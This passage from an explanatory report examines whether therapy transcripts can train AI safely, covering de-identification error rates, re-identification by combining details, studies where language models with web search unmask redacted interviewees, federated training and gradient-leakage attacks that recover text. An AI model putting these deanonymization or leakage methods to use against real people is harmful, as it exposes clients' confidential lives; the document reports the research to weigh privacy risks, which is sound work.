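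Tools can do much worse on unfamiliar text. Burkin cites a model trained on other hospital records that found only 39% of the names in the same collection of nursing notes. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, missed 159 names in tutoring conversations and mistook harmless numbers for identifiers. More than 99% of the numbers it labelled as US driving licences were not identifying. *RedactOR* (2025) reports that a second check, on the audio of clinical recordings, caught names that the transcript check had missed.

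Even a low error rate matters over an hour of talk. If a session contains 40 identifying details and a tool finds each one with a probability of 99%, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

In practice, misses probably cluster in the same transcripts, so the share of affected sessions would be lower.

A tool can replace each name with a tag such as "[NAME]" or with an invented name. Invented names make it harder for a reader to spot a real name that the tool missed. Zhao and Field (2025), in *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, used this idea to generate new text from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. When they gave a model three real examples without protection, half of the passages it wrote repeated a real identifier. Giving the model invented details and blocking the real ones reduced this to zero. But the passages still shared much of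 their wording with the originals, scoring 0.36 on a measure of overlap, compared with 0.43 without protection. The test also counted only direct identifiers, so a passage could pass even if it told a real person's story under a false name.

### Why a life story identifies someone

*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. A neighbour could recognise the patient from that description even though it contains no name. The paper also cites a study of Edinburgh hospital records, which found that having several records from the same patient increases the risk of re-identification. Records of a long course of therapy are therefore harder to anonymise than the record of a single session.

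Ordinary details can also identify a patient when combined. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a clinician describing a patient to a chatbot one detail at a time. After each detail, they counted how many of 133,262 synthetic patients still matched (*k*). This number eventually fell below five for 79.9% of patients, usually after about seven details such as age group, ethnicity and main diagnosis. By the end, 64.6% of patients were the only match for their description.

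*k* would fall more slowly in a larger population, and even a small *k* does not reveal a name unless an attacker has another source that connects the details with a person. In 2013, the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney used newspaper stories as that source. She matched 35 of 81 stories about people hospitalized in Washington State to records in a state dataset that contained no names. The fire chief from the earlier example is exposed in the same way because the local news covered his warehouse fire.

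### Attacks with language models

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used a standard tool to remove identifiers from the notes of 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to guess each patient's sex, borough, insurance type, neighbourhood income and the date of the note. They compared the guesses with a list of all the patients and picked at random among those who matched. This method found the right patient in up to 0.34% of cases, about 37 times the rate for guessing the most common values. A real attacker would rarely have the complete list, but could use a stronger model and look for clues in the details of the notes instead of picking at random.

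Newer models can search the web for those clues. For *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a model wrote 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. Reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The best models then identified about 48% of the people. Three open models identified 15% to 28% without searching, because they had learned about these people in training.

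Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the interviewee. Masking any remaining names and places with Presidio reduced the models' average success only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of the people. Replacing true details with false ones cut the average to 34%. Some models flagged the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

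| Study | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Hospital notes without listed identifiers | 0.34% of patients identified |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviews about using AI at work, redacted | 43 verified matches (3.4%) |
| Wen and Li | 143 synthetic interviews after name masking | 85.3% identified by at least one model |

Smaller tests on the scientists among those 1,250 interviews found higher identification rates. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews to published work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a model proposed identities for 11 of 33 scientists, though two of the matches were doubtful. Scientists are easy to identify because they describe research they have published.

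Most therapy clients have no comparable public record of what they discuss, so the 85.3% would greatly overstate the average client's risk from a stranger. But none of these tests includes an attacker who already knows the client, such as a former husband who could recognise a transcript from its account of one argument.

Ford and colleagues consider the risk very low when approved researchers use de-identified text in a secure environment, under supervision and restrictions. This conclusion is consistent with the attacks, which assume that someone can take the text and search freely. A public chatbot trained in such an environment would fall between the two cases, because it could repeat passages to people outside.

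### What removal costs

How much redaction hurts a model's performance depends on the task. Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, trained small models on ordinary text and on text with names, places, dates and similar details removed. The models judged whether film reviews were positive just as accurately after redaction, but one model's score on questions about a passage fell from 74.9 to 57.7.

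The researchers also gave redacted problems to larger models without retraining them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96.9% of a set of arithmetic problems in their original form and 44.6% after full redaction. When only names, places and organisations were removed, it solved 90.1%. In puzzles about people swapping objects, accuracy fell from 100% to below 10%, partly because redaction replaced every person's name with the same "[NAME]" placeholder.

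A therapy transcript has a similar problem if redaction turns a client's account of what Anna told Ruth about Clare into what "[NAME]" told "[NAME]" about "[NAME]". Giving each person one invented name throughout would keep the relationships clear. A model could probably learn from redacted text that a therapist asks questions before giving advice, but Pal and colleagues did not test conversation. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (Landes, Chaise and colleagues, 2025) compared training on masked text with training on realistic replacements, but it tested the models on finding identifiers.

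The most cautiously de-identified records can't be used to teach a model dialogue. Before krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people, gave its chats to researchers, it replaced names, reduced words to their stems and shuffled the word order, according to *Predicting recurrent chat contact in a psychological intervention for the youth*. It also deleted every word that appeared in fewer than five chats. The researchers could still study which words were associated with young people returning to the service, but not what a counsellor said after a child mentioned self-harm.

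### Recordings from community clinics

Real session data needs a lot of cleaning even after de-identification. Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues examined 22,337 transcripts from 50 American behavioural health programmes in *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* (2025). Between 2020 and 2024, Eleos Health, whose software helps clinicians write notes, had recorded and transcribed the sessions and de-identified the transcripts.

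Reviewers read parts of 100 transcripts and found that 46 had few or no errors, 36 had clear errors and 18 needed a closer look. Among the 36, the most common fault was confusion about who was speaking (42%), followed by incomprehensible text (34%). In some cases the software had recorded answering machines, conversations between colleagues or a rap song instead of a session.

About a quarter of the files came from organisations such as universities that were running mock sessions or trials. Naim and colleagues excluded these and used Claude 3 Sonnet to classify 850 of the remaining transcripts. It labelled 113 as something other than a treatment session. In a small check, its labels matched those of two human raters on 35 of the 44 transcripts where the raters agreed. Most of the errors were case management labelled as therapy, so the true share of unsuitable recordings may be higher.

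Confusing the speakers is especially harmful when training a chatbot, because a transcript with the labels reversed would teach the model to answer like the client. The paper's counts of 8.4 million nouns for clients and only 32,591 for therapists may be a sign of this problem, since such a large gap is implausible unless the labels or the count went wrong.

Naim and colleagues estimate that about half of the transcripts are suitable for further analysis. That would leave roughly 11,000 sessions, far more than most research archives hold. Three of the six researchers worked for Eleos and a fourth consulted for it, but they had little reason to exaggerate faults in the company's data.

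Cleaning transcripts can also remove useful behaviour. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* deleted fillers and short therapist replies such as "Okay" and "Yeah" from its real sessions, then merged neighbouring turns by the same speaker. This makes a therapist's technique easier to rate, but a client who paused often and whose therapist encouraged them to continue then seems to have spoken fluently for several minutes.

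### What researchers use sessions for

Researchers with access to therapy sessions often use them to classify or measure therapy rather than to train a model to conduct it. *LLMs Underperform on Classifying Anxiety and Depression Using Therapy Conversations* (2026) used 3,503 transcripts published by Alexander Street. The task was to identify whether the clinician had labeled each session with anxiety, depression, both or neither. The researchers removed the words "anxiety" and "depression" from the transcripts, along with notes of laughter.

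None of the language models trained on 80% of the sessions and tested on the rest clearly outperformed a much simpler method based on word counts and emotion dictionaries. In a separate test on 200 transcripts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did worse without further training. The paper presents these results as a limit of language models in 2026, but its newest model dates from May 2024. The failures do show a real difficulty with the sessions, in which clients often talked about a relative's illness or mixed their problems with everyday conversation.

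*The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration* used recordings from Sentio's clinic. Staff matched each session with a symptom questionnaire the client had completed beforehand, and the researchers compared the answers with the session's emotional tone.

Analyzing session records is easier to approve than training a chatbot on them, because the result can be a label or a statistic, which reveals far less than a chatbot that might repeat a client's sentence. Analysis also needs less data, since a few hundred sessions can show whether tone changes with symptoms.

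### One round of federated training

Federated training avoids collecting the sessions in one place. In the standard method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, one round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to each clinic.
2. Each clinic trains its copy on its own sessions.
3. The clinics return their changed models, or only the changes.
4. The server averages them and starts the next round with the result.

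Clinics with more data normally count for more:

new model = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × (model from clinic *k*)

where *n*ₖ is the number of sessions at clinic *k* and *n* is the total. If three clinics have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 sessions, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A therapist in private practice with 50 transcripts would hardly affect the average, even if she had suitable hardware.

Federated training also makes bad data harder to notice because the developer cannot read the sessions. Each clinic has to find its own errors, such as answering-machine messages and reversed speaker labels. Clinics that use different treatments may also send conflicting updates. If one teaches breathing exercises during panic and another asks clients to stay with the fear, averaging their updates may not produce a model that gives coherent therapy.

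### How updates can leak text

Many language models have a table with one row of numbers for each word or piece of a word. In the simplest form of training, only the rows for words in the training text change, so someone who sees a clinic's update to the model may learn that the clinic's sessions mentioned a particular drug or a rare surname.

More advanced attacks recover whole sentences. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han adjusted random inputs until they produced the same gradient as the private data, which recovered both images and text. In *DAGER* (2024), Petrov and colleagues recovered entire batches of text exactly from language model gradients. These attacks work best when the attacker sees the result of a single training step. Recovery becomes harder if a clinic trains on thousands of sessions before sending anything.

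With secure aggregation, each clinic splits its update into shares that look random, and the server can reconstruct only the total. This hides the individual updates but does not stop the final model from memorising a session from one clinic. Federated training is differentially private only if someone also clips the updates and adds noise, as in DP-SGD.

### Simulated and real collaborations

Borger and colleagues (2022) simulated two institutions using federated training on psychiatric notes to predict which patients would become violent. The federated model outperformed models trained at either institution alone and did about as well as one trained on the pooled notes. Peng and colleagues (2024) divided eight collections of biomedical text among simulated sites and trained models to find medical terms and the relations between them. Federated training consistently outperformed training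 at one site, but only sometimes matched training on the pooled text.

A simulation can measure how much averaging degrades a model, but it leaves out many difficulties of real collaborations, such as incompatible record systems and legal disagreements over contracts. Dayan and colleagues (2021) used federated training at 20 real institutions to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. The shared model was on average 16% better than models trained at one site. This is evidence that hospitals can cooperate in this way, but the model used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot can learn therapy through federated training.

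| Study | Sites | Data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borger and colleagues | 2, simulated | Psychiatric notes | Similar to pooled training |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulated | Biomedical text | Sometimes similar to pooled training |
| Xue and colleagues (MindChat) | 10, simulated | 5,700 synthetic counselling sessions | Better than the starting model |
| Dayan and colleagues | 20, real | X-rays and clinical measurements | Better than single-site training |

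Of the four, only MindChat produced a counsellor's replies, and it was trained on sessions that involved no real clients. The results for notes may not carry over to counselling, because predicting violence from a note requires one answer, while a therapist's next question depends on the whole conversation.

### Synthetic text from distributed summaries

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that avoids sending models back and forth. Each person's device turns one text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The device shortens the list to 20 numbers and uses them to assign the text to a group.

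Each device reports its encrypted group with a set probability. If a group has 100 people and each reports with a probability of 0.3, the server receives 30 reports on average, and it discards groups with fewer than 30. For the remaining groups, two servers combine the participants' embeddings with noise to produce a differentially private average. Another model turns the average back into text, and GPT-2 can write variations of that text. Users take part in only two short phases, but they must trust that the two servers will not collude.

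Bao and colleagues simulated this on one machine with restaurant reviews, chatbot queries and similar texts, about a million per dataset. On their main measures of similarity, the method roughly matched or beat Private Evolution, which normally requires the texts to be in one place. It did worse on a harder test with the reviews. With ε = 4, a classifier based on the new method predicted the star rating correctly in at most 35% of cases, compared with 49% for Private Evolution, 63% for real reviews and 20% for guessing. The paraphrased reviews had scored almost perfectly on the similarity measures, so those measures are a poor guide to how useful a text is for training.

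The method deliberately leaves out rare texts. In the experiments, a text counted as rare if fewer than 100 others had a similar meaning, and the synthetic texts almost never resembled one. This protects a client with an unusual story better than differential privacy alone, but the method would also leave out rare emergencies, such as the new mother's remark about the baby in the cot.

The method also suits therapy poorly in other ways. It protects one text per person, but a client may have dozens of sessions. Averaging the embeddings of whole sessions might preserve their subject, such as grief or insomnia, but probably not the order in which a therapist asked questions. Averaging the embeddings of individual exchanges might work better.

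### Permissions that remain

The clients in the Eleos data consented to secondary research by the company and could opt out, but their consent does not clearly cover training a commercial AI therapist. In the UK and the EU, text without names usually still counts as personal data. For legal consultations, removing names also does not solve the problem of privilege.

Federated training leaves some legal problems unsolved. A clinic that trains a model on its sessions is still using health data and needs a legal basis for that purpose, even if no transcript leaves the building. If someone could reconstruct a session from a model update, sending the update might itself disclose confidential information, and a law firm would face the same risk.

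A client's data is difficult to withdraw under both de-identification and federated training. A clinic can delete its own copy of a transcript, but it cannot recall de-identified copies that others have downloaded. Federated training creates no such copies, but reliably removing the client's influence from the shared model could require repeating the training at every clinic.
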